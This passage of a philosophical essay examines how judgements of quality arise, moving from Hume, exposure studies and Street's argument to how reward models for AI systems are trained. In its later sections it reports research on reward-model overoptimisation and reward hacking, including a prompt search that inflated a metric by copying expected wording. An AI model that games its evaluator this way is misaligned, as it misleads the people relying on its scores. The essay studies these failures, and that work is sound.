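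Another possibility is that people judge on other people's behalf. The wine judge may be estimating how much buyers would value the wine. She could do this even if she had never been a drinker, because she could have learned from tutors who corrected her. This explanation also covers the critic, who recommends films to readers, and the man with the song, who wouldn't play it at a friend's wedding.

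But someone can predict what others value without valuing anything. The wine judge also seems to do more than predict what buyers will like, since she might give a gold medal to an austere wine that she expects most of them to dislike. If she is judging for the few who would appreciate it, we need to know what makes them the right people to judge for.

Byrnes, who theorises that a single brain signal called valence determines whether each thought is kept or discarded, suggests another possibility. People have valences for their own attitudes as well as for things. A smoker trying to quit may find the thought of a cigarette very attractive and the thought of her craving very unattractive, so she wants to smoke but doesn't want to want to. Similarly, the man may love the song but dislike being someone who loves it. Byrnes adds that such attitudes strongly influence what people say they value,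 because speakers think about how listeners will react.

This explanation fits a man who is ashamed of the song better than one who is cheerful about it. Shame may also have nothing to do with quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) reports a study of guilty pleasures by Kris Goffin and Florian Cova, who concluded that people feel guilty about breaking social norms, not aesthetic ones. A teenager whose friends all like punk might be ashamed of loving Mozart without thinking any less of Mozart. To exclude such cases, Byrnes would have to say that the man dislikes loving the song because he thinks it is bad, and then the attitude depends on the judgement it was supposed to explain.

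In a cheerful man's case, earlier experience is a better explanation. He may have learned from hundreds of songs that lazy rhymes and predictable tunes soon become tiresome, so he judges this song to be bad. He loves it anyway because it was playing everywhere the summer he turned nineteen.

Together, these explanations cover all four cases, but they weaken the premise to the claim that a judgement of quality comes from somebody's valuations at some time. If a defender of the premise can choose the person and the time after hearing the judgement, she can explain any judgement, so she has to choose them beforehand.

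This complicates the nausea experiment in the café. If the woman is estimating what other people would enjoy, her nausea need not change her judgement, because it isn't evidence about their enjoyment. So if she still calls the filter coffee better, her judgement could still depend on what she believes about other people's valuations. The experimenter could test this by persuading her that filter coffee now makes everyone sick.

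### Whether a verdict can be correct

When researchers ask people directly, most deny that a judgement of beauty can be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes surveys in many countries in which Cova and colleagues presented two people who disagreed about whether something, such as a sunset, was beautiful. Most participants said that neither person was correct. But when Cova later asked who had said something true, 40% said that only one of them had, and 39% said that both had. When the disagreement was about whether something was made of steel, 71% said that only one had.

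People may still argue as if there were a right answer, and they also think a judgement can go wrong. In another of Cova's studies, participants were less likely to accept as true the claim that the Eiffel Tower is beautiful if the person making it was on drugs. How the judgement came about seems to have bothered them.

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to explain how one judgement that depends on feeling could be better than another. He denied that beauty is in things themselves, but he thought it absurd to rank the now forgotten poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He compared this to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

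Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste the wine in a large cask. Both say the wine is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them both. When the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The key shows that both men had detected something in the wine that the people laughing at them had missed, but it doesn't show that a taste of leather makes wine worse. Someone who tasted the leather and liked it would not have made any mistake that emptying the cask could reveal. To support the claim that leather makes the wine worse, Hume relied on the feelings of people suited to judge.

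Hume thought that good critics can detect small differences, have had practice, have compared many works, are free of prejudice, and have the good sense to see what a work is for and whether its parts serve that purpose. Where such critics agree, their joint verdict is the standard of taste. People can also judge a work by whether it keeps pleasing readers over time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased them in the London and Paris of Hume's day, whereas a bad poet's popularity depends on fashion or influence and doesn't last.

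Hume allowed for some blameless disagreement. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any of these ages.

The standard helps the selection account by explaining how someone's verdict could be wrong, without the account having to add a new source of value. A man who prefers Ogilby is wrong if better-equipped readers would feel otherwise, and their feelings can come from valuation, just as anyone else's can. Because the wine judge is estimating what good tasters would feel, she could give a gold medal to a wine that few people like.

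But Hume doesn't make clear why an ordinary drinker should care. If she enjoys a cheap wine and an expert doesn't, it isn't obvious that she would gain anything by acquiring the expert's palate. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson suggested in 2002 that works that last are evidence of how much there is to enjoy. A reader who follows the critics who appreciate these works can therefore expect richer pleasures, on his view. This assumes that the works have lasted because of their quality.

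### Seeing bad paintings more often

The psychologist James Cutting had given a reason to doubt that. Psychologists had long known of the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after seeing it repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing it. Cutting (2003) tested it with Impressionist paintings. In a university course on visual perception, he showed slides of paintings for a few seconds each, without comment, and showed the lesser-known works four times as often as the famous ones. At the end of the term, the students chose between paintings in pairs. They preferred the lesser-known ones more often than students who had not taken the course did.

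Each pair consisted of paintings by the same artist, from about the same time and with similar content and colours, so the students weren't simply choosing Monet over a minor painter. Cutting also found that adults' preferences correlated with how often each picture had been reproduced, while children's did not. Perhaps the children hadn't yet spent years seeing the famous pictures on posters and calendars.

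If people like a famous painting because it is everywhere, and it is everywhere because people like it, its survival is weak evidence of its quality. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested whether repeated viewing also makes people like bad paintings more. They chose work by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". For comparison they used landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais.

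The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* describes a study of more than 100 students. One group saw some of the pictures once and others four or five times, then rated how much they liked them. A control group rated them without the earlier viewings. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, said that people came to like the Millais paintings more, but this increase was not statistically significant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

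Meskin and colleagues suggest that looking at a painting again helps people see what is good or bad about it. If so, famous paintings may have survived partly because they still seemed good after many viewings, and Hume's test of time could still be a reliable guide to quality.

In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one bad painter can't represent all bad art. Kinkade differs from Millais in his period, his colours and much else besides quality, and any of these differences could have caused the fall. Cutting would want at least two good and two bad painters from the same period, with similar results for the two in each group. He readily accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art. He also denies having claimed that quality doesn't matter. He left it out of his explanation of how paintings become famous because he didn't know how to measure it,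 and he lists exposure as only one of six causes, which also include early purchases by collectors and publicity from art historians.

The students may also just have been bored. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes research in which repetition tends to lower ratings when people judge the pictures every time, and to raise them when people first see the pictures without judging them and rate them later. The Kinkade experiment used the second arrangement, so the procedure alone would not lead us to expect boredom. But people may tire of simple or obvious pictures sooner. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, an experience gains value by preparing the viewer for later ones, so a simple picture would lose value once viewers had nothing left to learn from it. In that case, the fall in ratings would show that Kinkade's paintings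 are easy to learn, not that they are bad, unless being easy to learn is part of what makes a painting bad.

Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, propose repeated viewing as a rough test of quality. While planning follow-up experiments, they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art. They dropped him after coming to like his paintings more, reasoning that they should have come to like bad paintings less. Unless the test is already known to work, a study of whether repeated viewing lowers liking for bad art can't exclude the artists for whom it doesn't. It would be better to have critics choose the bad paintings in advance and to keep those paintings whatever the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the Kinkade result eleven years later without citing a replication.

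### First glances and second looks

Even a larger experiment of this kind might not reveal much about judgements of quality. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, notes that Cutting's students usually answered in less than a second. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours with a painting before he trusted his opinion of it. The critic Clement Greenberg was known for deciding at first sight, and Pirsig, who held that people recognise quality before they think, might have agreed with him. Nanay thinks that a first impression is not a considered judgement, but that it would be surprising if the two were unrelated.

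Nanay's main objection is that the experiments concern repeated viewings of the same picture. If a student often sees one landscape by Alfred Sisley and comes to like it, that doesn't show what she thinks of his other landscapes. To argue that exposure forms people's taste, researchers would have to show that seeing some paintings in a style makes people like unfamiliar ones in the same style. Nanay suspects this does happen. Film critics who grew up on the European art films of the 1960s now admire newer directors, such as Béla Tarr, who compose their shots in similar ways. Cutting agrees that such an experiment is worth doing, and mentions one in which people who had repeatedly seen certain Chinese characters or polygons also came to like new ones slightly more.

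Other research suggests that thinking about a picture can make people like it more when just seeing it does not. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people with little experience of art came to like difficult portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they only became familiar with them. People who knew more about art came to like the portraits more even without being told to evaluate them, perhaps because they evaluated them anyway. This fits Hume's view that practice improves judgement, though it might also show that people come to like what they work at.

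It is unclear whether practice also keeps people from rating works higher because they are familiar. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, people gave an average rating of 3.4 to works they had seen in an earlier session and 3.2 to new ones. When the researchers looked at each group separately, neither experts nor people with no training showed this difference, so the study doesn't show that expertise removes it.

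### The same wine three times

Critics can hardly set a standard if their own judgements of the same thing vary. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who ran a winery, tested judges' consistency at the California State Fair wine competition. From 2005 to 2008, he had each panel taste certain wines three times, with all three samples of a wine poured from the same bottle and mixed in with about thirty other wines. The judges didn't know about the repeats.

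Only about one judge in ten kept their three scores for the same wine within a single medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

These were experienced tasters, so training evidently doesn't make tasters reliable when they judge thirty wines in a row. But that task is hard, and each wine may affect how the next one tastes, so a judge might do better with three wines and an hour to think.

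Hume's standard is the joint verdict of several critics, and combining their verdicts removes some of the error. Suppose a judge's score for a wine typically strays four points from her own long-run average. If $n$ judges stray independently, their average typically strays by

$\dfrac{4}{\sqrt{n}}$

so four judges together stray by 2 points and sixteen by only 1. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. If they all expect a dark wine to be rich, sixteen of them will overrate it as confidently as one. The average shows what judges of this kind tend to value, which Hume would accept as the standard only if they are free of such prejudices.

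### What a cause says about truth

Even if neuroscientists could trace every step that led the woman in the café to call the filter coffee better, that wouldn't show she was wrong. They could also trace every step that led her to believe it was raining, and the rain would be one of the causes.

Whether to trust a judgement of quality depends on whether its cause would have produced the same verdict whatever the thing was like. In Plassmann's wine experiment, people enjoyed the same wine more when they believed it was expensive. The price would have raised their enjoyment of a poor wine as much as a good one, so the pleasure it added was little evidence of the wine's quality. Hume's tasters, by contrast, complained of a leather taste because there was leather in the cask. Valuation presumably played a part in both cases, so we can't decide whether to trust a verdict just from knowing that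 it came from valuation.

Suppose half of all films are good. If a critic praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, her praise raises the chance that a film is good from 50% to 80%. If she praises 80% of both, the chance stays at 50%. She is still right about half of the films she praises, but her praise is no evidence that a film is good.

However, someone has to know which films are good to calculate her success rate. People can confirm a taste of leather by emptying the cask and looking inside, but they can only check goodness against further judgements, which also come from valuation.

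### Street's argument against realism

The philosopher Sharon Street turned this difficulty into an argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If realism is true, either that influence has nothing to do with the independent facts about value, or it is related to them.
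3. If it has nothing to do with them, people's values could match those facts only by a remarkable coincidence.
4. If it is related to them, the relation must be that our ancestors reproduced more successfully because they could grasp what was really good. This is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists must either accept that people probably know almost nothing about value or rely on a poor explanation, and it is better to give up realism.

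Street supports the first step by pointing out that people nearly everywhere value their own survival and their children's welfare, and that ancestors who valued these things would have left more descendants. She argues that evolution shaped our opinions indirectly, by giving people basic tendencies to be for some things and against others, which culture and reasoning then developed.

For the third step, she compares someone who relies on such tendencies to a sailor who wants to reach Bermuda but lets the wind and tides carry his boat. He might get there, but only by luck. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from his own theory. If there is a true morality that doesn't depend on human drives, he expects people who reflect on their values to reach it only by coincidence.

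Street doubts that careful thought could correct evolution's influence on human values, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, which evolution also influenced.

The fourth step depends on comparing two explanations of why parents value their children. One is that caring for children really is good, and that knowing this helped our ancestors. The other is that parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants. The second explanation is complete without the claim that caring is good. By contrast, an ancestor who saw a leopard survived because there was a leopard, so an explanation of eyesight has to include the leopard.

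David Enoch (2010) replied for the realists that evolution could have led people towards truths about value without anyone having to detect them. If survival is at least somewhat good, then by making people value what helped them survive, evolution made them value something good. The match between their values and the facts would then not be a coincidence, even though goodness played no part in producing those values.

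Enoch assumes that survival is good, which is just the kind of belief that Street has called into question. He can answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without using their eyes at some point. But creatures that had evolved to value something dreadful could defend themselves in the same way, by assuming that the dreadful thing is somewhat good. Enoch has shown that realists can explain how their beliefs would come to be true if they are roughly right to begin with, but he hasn't given doubters a reason to think that they are.

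Street's argument may not apply to most judgements of quality. People set the standard for a good knife because they want to cut things, so nobody has to suppose that the standard is independent of what people value. The same may be true of coffee. Hume's standard depends on what good critics feel, so Street could accept something like it. Her argument counts only against a bolder claim, for instance that one fugue would still be better than another even if no possible listener cared for it.

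### What an improved self would value

Street's alternative is that value depends on what people value. This makes it easy to explain how people know about value, but harder to explain how they can be wrong about it. Many philosophers therefore hold that a thing is valuable for someone if she would value it under better conditions, such as if she knew all the facts and were thinking clearly. On this view, a woman who wants a drink and mistakes a glass of petrol for gin is wrong to value it, because she wouldn't if she knew what it was.

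The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to this view but doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. Mistakes like the one about the petrol are easy to identify, because the woman already has an aim and the petrol doesn't serve it. He thinks the difficulties begin when improving someone would change her aims. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, and most people who read it become egoists. An unselfish man learns that it would make him one too. His improved self might have read it and seen the truth in it, or might have avoided it as a kind of brainwashing. He can't settle this by asking which self sees what is really valuable, because on this view nothing is valuable for him until the right self has been chosen.

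Having all the facts may not be enough to pick out the right self. Someone who knew everything would need a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. It isn't clear that he should trust this being over his own preference for a world full of happy puppies. The order in which someone learns the facts might also affect what she ends up valuing.

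The man could instead choose the method of improvement he now favours, but he may be torn between several, and the one he favours may be a mistake. If he asks which method his improved self would favour, his reasoning is circular, since he needs a method to find out who that self is. A brainwashed person may also approve of the process that brainwashed him, so approving of a method afterwards is little evidence that it was a good one.

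Byrnes has the same worry for a different reason. A person who comes to like a new way of thinking about her values will use it in the next step of her reasoning, so each step can change the rules for later ones. In mathematics, by contrast, the axioms fix what follows from them, however someone proves it. People also differ in how strongly they feel compassion or the wish for admiration, and he expects that they would reach different conclusions.

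Hume's critic is a more modest kind of improved self, with a sharper palate and more practice but the same human feelings. Carlsmith's question still applies to her. For example, a wine judge who has tasted ten thousand wines may love a sour, cloudy one that she would once have poured away. Practice may have taught her to taste what is good in it, or she may just be tired of ordinary wine.

Carlsmith allows that different methods of improvement might lead to much the same values, or that people could accept some vagueness, as they do when they call someone bald without knowing exactly where baldness begins. Suppose the woman in the café could taste both coffees when she was rested, in either order, with the labels hidden, and after a month of practice. If she preferred the filter coffee under nearly all such conditions, she would be right, by her own standards, to call it better. If her preference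 kept changing with the conditions, neither coffee would be better for her. Her friend might prefer the milky one just as consistently, and unless some standard applies to them both, each of them would be right.

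## What this implies for building artificial evaluators

To build a machine that rates things such as coffees, engineers ask many people which of two things is better and train the machine to predict their answers. They can do this without first settling whether one standard applies to different people. Engineers call this machine a reward model because they use its scores as rewards when they train another model, usually one that writes text.

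### Learning from comparisons

To train a reward model for a chatbot, engineers show people two answers to the same question and have them pick the better one. The reward model is a neural network that reads an answer and produces a single number, its score. If answers $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the engineers assume that the chance of someone preferring $a$ is

$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$

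This is the logistic rule for choice again, with scores in place of learned values and a sensitivity of 1. If two options score 2.0 and 0.5, the first has about an 82% chance of being chosen.

Each comparison moves the scores. In the simplest version, when someone picks $a$,

$r_a \leftarrow r_a + \alpha(1 - P) \qquad r_b \leftarrow r_b - \alpha(1 - P)$

where $P$ is the chance that the model gave to that choice and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose two essays both start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 1. The model gives each essay a 50% chance, so when the first reader picks essay $a$, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted chance rises to 73%. When a second reader picks the same essay, the scores become 0.77 and −0.77, and the chance rises to 82%. In a real reward model the scores all depend on the same network, so correcting the score of one essay also changes the scores of similar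 essays.

The gap between the scores would keep growing if every reader picked essay $a$, but would stay around 1.5 if 82% of them did. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one thing, rather than how much better they think it is. If everyone slightly prefers a clean cup to one with a faint smudge, the gap will be large. If 60% of people love filter coffee and can't stand milky coffee, and the other 40% feel the reverse, the gap will be only 0.4, even though everyone thinks one is much better than the other.

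Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the percentage, because the formula uses only differences. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 82%. A reward model trained in this way learns which of two outputs is better, but its scores have no zero point above which an output is good. It can pick the less dreadful of two dreadful poems, but its scores don't indicate that both are dreadful.

A human critic learns from reward, which has a zero point because a drink can move the body closer to its set point or further from it. The values a person learns from such rewards have the same zero, so a person can judge whether a cup of coffee is worth having without comparing it to another cup. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such zero, although having one isn't enough to provide a standard for judging fugues.

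Engineers can add a zero point by asking people a second question, such as whether they would accept the answer at all. If $t$ is the score at which half of them would,

$P(\text{accept } a) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - t)}}$

If the threshold $t$ is 1.0, 73% of people would accept the answer that scores 2.0, and 38% would accept the one that scores 0.5. The threshold depends on who answered the question and what they wanted the answer for.

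### When high scores stop meaning high quality

Engineers can use a reward model to pick the best of many answers, or to train a chatbot to write answers that score highly. Either way, they are searching for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more answers they search through, the more likely the top-scoring one is overrated.

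Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people grade every answer would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. As they searched harder for answers that a small model scored highly, the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of $n$ answers, the large model's score followed the curve

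$\text{gain} = \sqrt{K}\,(a - b\sqrt{K}), \qquad K = \ln n - 1 + \dfrac{1}{n}$

Here $K$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the results are:

| Answers to pick from | $K$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The small model would give its winner a higher score at each step, but after about 1,400 answers the winner would be getting worse.

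Some flawed evaluators don't produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly, so searching harder does no harm. Searching harder is harmful when the evaluator's errors favour the answers a search tends to find. In one example, an automatic search for better prompts raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was just copying the expected wording and identified defects no more precisely than before.

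More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much an evaluator trained on $M$ comparisons can improve another model's answers. Roughly,

$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$

The search is like choosing the best of many random draws. The best draw improves only slowly as the number of draws grows, and a few comparisons aren't enough to identify it. If $K$ isn't the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles $\log M$ from 6.9 to 13.8, so a thousand times as much labelling yields only about 41% more improvement. Engineers can also use the formula to decide how far to search. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further search mostly exploits the evaluator's mistakes.

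Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well for evaluators of several sizes, even with noise added to the labels. But the "true" scores came from a larger reward model, as in the work by Gao and colleagues, so the experiments show how well small models can imitate a large one. People differ from one another and change their minds, so the formula may fit their verdicts less well.

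An evaluator that does better in tests does not always stay better when engineers optimise against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On validation tests, these models consistently beat models that answered directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once researchers used them to train another model.

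### Writing with the mistakes removed

An evaluator could do well on most comparisons just by spotting errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can also recognise good writing when neither text contains a mistake. They had twenty language models write stories, poems, advertisements and other pieces in English and Chinese, and threw out about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the task. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two out of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

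Four reward models that directly output a score matched the annotators' choices on 52.7% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. General language models did about as well, at 53.9%. Yet reward models reach 95% on a standard test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches these models to detect errors.

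They also report that reward models that reason before choosing reach 81.8%, which is the English score of the best of three such models. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Among general language models, those built to reason did no better than the others, so reasoning alone can't explain the best model's success.

The study has some problems. The published results give two different reward models almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error, so the 52.7% may be slightly wrong. The researchers matched the texts for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts still varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. They also emphasise how much a single model's accuracy varies between genres, for example from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But 18.2% is two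 out of eleven, and nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so some of this variation may come from tiny samples. Newer models might also do better. Even so, such a large drop from 95% is hard to explain away.

### Scientific taste

Researchers also judge quality when they choose which ideas to pursue. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and about the same time, and trained language models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose the right paper in both orders, so a model that always picked the paper listed first would score 0.

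Their best model judged 82.7% of the pairs in the main test correctly. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model from OpenAI that they had not trained for the task, judged 81.6% correctly, and the difference of 1.1 percentage points could be chance. The improvement over the same model before training, which judged 69.7% correctly, is more impressive. Training also improved the model's predictions for papers published later and its predictions of reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference.

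Tong and colleagues cite Hume's standard of taste in support of this measure. But Hume's judges had to be practised and free of prejudice, and nobody checks whether citing researchers are before counting their citations. Researchers also cite papers because the papers are well known, or to dispute them.

The same team used one of its evaluators to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model produced a group of ideas, the evaluator compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are, so this method has no zero point either. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

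In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict a different label, the standing of the journal that had published an idea. In management research, a small trained model put 59.2% of ideas in the correct tier out of four. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members got 41.6% right, and eleven leading language models averaged 31.1%.

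This result does not show that the model judges ideas better than the editors do. The answer counted as correct was the journal's tier, which Gong and colleagues call a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not the truth about its quality. They also removed each study's methods and results, which editors normally see before deciding. An editor who thought highly of an idea from a minor journal may have been right about the idea, if the paper appeared there because the study was poor.

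The verdict of an expert who knows a question well can be a better guide to a paper's quality than citations or journal tiers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further computing power for experiments, and did all the engineering without help. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if for a leading conference. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have favoured their own approach, but they praised the literature reviews.

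The agents failed mainly in judgement. Their ideas were much like the original authors' first ones, but they dropped the most ambitious within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. Their evaluator, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed serious ones with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

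Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might help train better agents. But because both papers were bad, nobody can tell from this experiment whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected good papers too. The team got similar results when they gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to test newer models and more papers.

### What a designer should decide before collecting labels

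Anyone building an evaluator should say what it is for, control what people compare, ask about liking and quality separately, and expect prices and reputations to affect the answers. Some of these recommendations have stronger evidence than others.

Geach's point about "good" is a reason to state what an evaluator is for. A good idea for a funder who can accept nine failures in ten may be a bad idea for a student who has to finish in three years. The work on scientific taste uses one phrase for two purposes. Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years, depend on an author's connections, and aren't available to a reviewer who has to decide now. Someone who wants to predict influence could reply that journal tiers are a worse guide. The purpose also includes how the scores will be used, since an evaluator that is good enough to sort essays may be too easy to exploit when a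 model is trained to raise its scores. None of these teams trained evaluators for two stated purposes on the same material and compared their rankings.

What an item is compared with can change how people value it, as when Hsee's shoppers valued a set of plates differently alone and beside another set. The choice of comparisons also determines what an evaluator can learn. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test contain a factual error, and an evaluator gets 95% of those right but only guesses at the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, even though it can't tell which of two error-free items is better. A designer can guard against these problems by reporting results separately for pairs without errors, and by having every new item compared with the same reference items, some good and some bad. The test of creative writing directly supports the first precaution. The second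 rests on studies of people pricing goods, and someone should check whether people who rate chatbot answers show the same reversals.

Most comparison data come from asking people which answer they prefer, which mixes liking with quality. The man who plays a bad pop song every morning prefers it to songs he thinks are better. A user may similarly prefer an answer that flatters her to one that corrects her. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences pushes models towards agreeable, lenient assessments, as one would expect if the labels reflect liking. Even the writing test, which was about quality, used a single score for originality, style and emotional effect. A designer could ask the same people which answer they prefer and which is better, then train a separate evaluator on each set of responses. If the two evaluators ranked new items in nearly the same way, asking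 about quality separately would add little. So far the reasons for asking about it come mostly from cases like the man's, not from experiments with reward models.

The evidence that prestige affects labels is much stronger. People enjoyed the same wine more when they thought it was expensive, and in the study of journal tiers the label was a measure of prestige. The obvious precaution is to hide names and prices from the people who supply the labels, but this can't be done for citations, because researchers already knew the author and journal when they cited the paper. Tong and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their evaluators on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and published at about the same time. Training still improved accuracy, so the evaluators had not simply learned to recognise famous names, though they may have learned which topics are fashionable.

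Prestigious labels are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second review would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted. Researchers could measure the effect of prestige itself by repeating the wine experiment with abstracts, assigning journal names at random and seeing how much the ratings change.

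### Human preferences as a critic's values

Engineers might copy the brain's critic, the part that estimates future reward, instead of asking people for comparisons. A reward model differs from a critic because it scores a finished answer, and that score serves as the reward. Engineers who train a chatbot on those scores often also train a critic to predict the final score from a half-written answer.

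In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd proposes that people's preferences are largely the output of such a critic. On his view, when someone says she values freedom, she means nearly what an engineer means by value. Her brain has learned that the concept of freedom predicts future reward. He admits this is an extrapolation, because the best evidence comes from animals making short, easy predictions, such as that food will arrive three seconds after a light.

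If he is right, a machine built this way would be easier to control. An engineer could get it to think about human flourishing and then raise the value its critic gives to whatever concepts are active. The machine would pursue flourishing when it made plans, so nobody would have to shape its behaviour one action at a time. Herd notes that the engineer would still have to decide what people really want, find the right concepts inside the machine, and stop its values from shifting later.

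A commenter on the post objects that heroin would greatly excite his reward system, but it would be wrong to say he prefers it. He thinks his whole history has stored his avoidance of it in the actor, the part that selects behaviour. Herd replies that someone considering heroin also pictures withdrawal and a ruined life, and her critic gives these a very low value. If she didn't think of these consequences, he says, her decision would rest on the critic's prediction that the heroin would be wonderful.

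Herd's reply keeps the proposal viable but makes the critic's output harder to interpret. The output depends on what the person is thinking of, as in Byrnes's gym example, so an engineer who looked up the value of "heroin" would get different answers at different times. It also depends on recent experience. Herd notes that four food pellets produce a large dopamine response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 40% of that response in an animal that has recently had ten. He says this is why people aren't maximising any single quantity.

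There is a further problem if the aim is to judge quality, because even a perfect reading of the critic in the wine judge's brain would show only what she is inclined to pursue. She gave up alcohol, so that includes none of the wines she judges. An evaluator copied from her critic might have learned to avoid wine instead of learning to judge how good it is.

### Whether an evaluator needs something at stake

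The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". A machine with nothing to gain or lose might only be able to repeat other people's judgements of quality.

Haas agrees that minds care, and explains caring as assessing how things are going with respect to one's goals, whether the goal is survival or a cup of coffee. Engineers can build machines that do this, and she thinks they should stop designing only "thinking" machines.

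By this standard, an agent that learns a game by trial and error cares about winning, at least while it is learning. A reward model scores essays but seems not to care about them, because it has no goal that a good essay would advance. Engineers corrected its wrong predictions during training, and once they stopped, nothing further depended on whether it was right.

The example of the wine judge suggests that an evaluator doesn't need a current stake in what it evaluates, though the judge may still rely on her years of drinking wine. A reward model has no such experience, but it learns from people who do, and that may be enough for judging familiar kinds of wine.

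A stake helps most when there are no more labels, because it lets the evaluator get new evidence for itself. If a coffee has a high score but tastes foul, the woman finds out at the first sip, and the prediction error corrects her expectation. A reward model that overrates an essay will keep giving it a high score until someone collects new labels and retrains the model, which is why over-optimisation can go so far. The new evidence has to be relevant, though. Engineers could give a robot a need and a zero point by making it maintain its battery level, but running low on power would not help it judge fugues.

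A stake might also come from reflection. People change what they value by thinking about it, and then act differently. For example, someone who loses her religion may stop valuing prayer and so stop praying. Designers and users now choose an AI system's tasks, but one could build an agent that considers what is worth doing, checks its conclusions against its other beliefs, and acts on the result. Such an agent could reject its own earlier standards, which a reward model can't do. But reflection has to start from some evaluations. People can start from their own pleasure and pain and work out by empathy what is good or bad for others. A machine without pleasure and pain would have to start from what people have written, and might reason its way to values nobody would want it to have.

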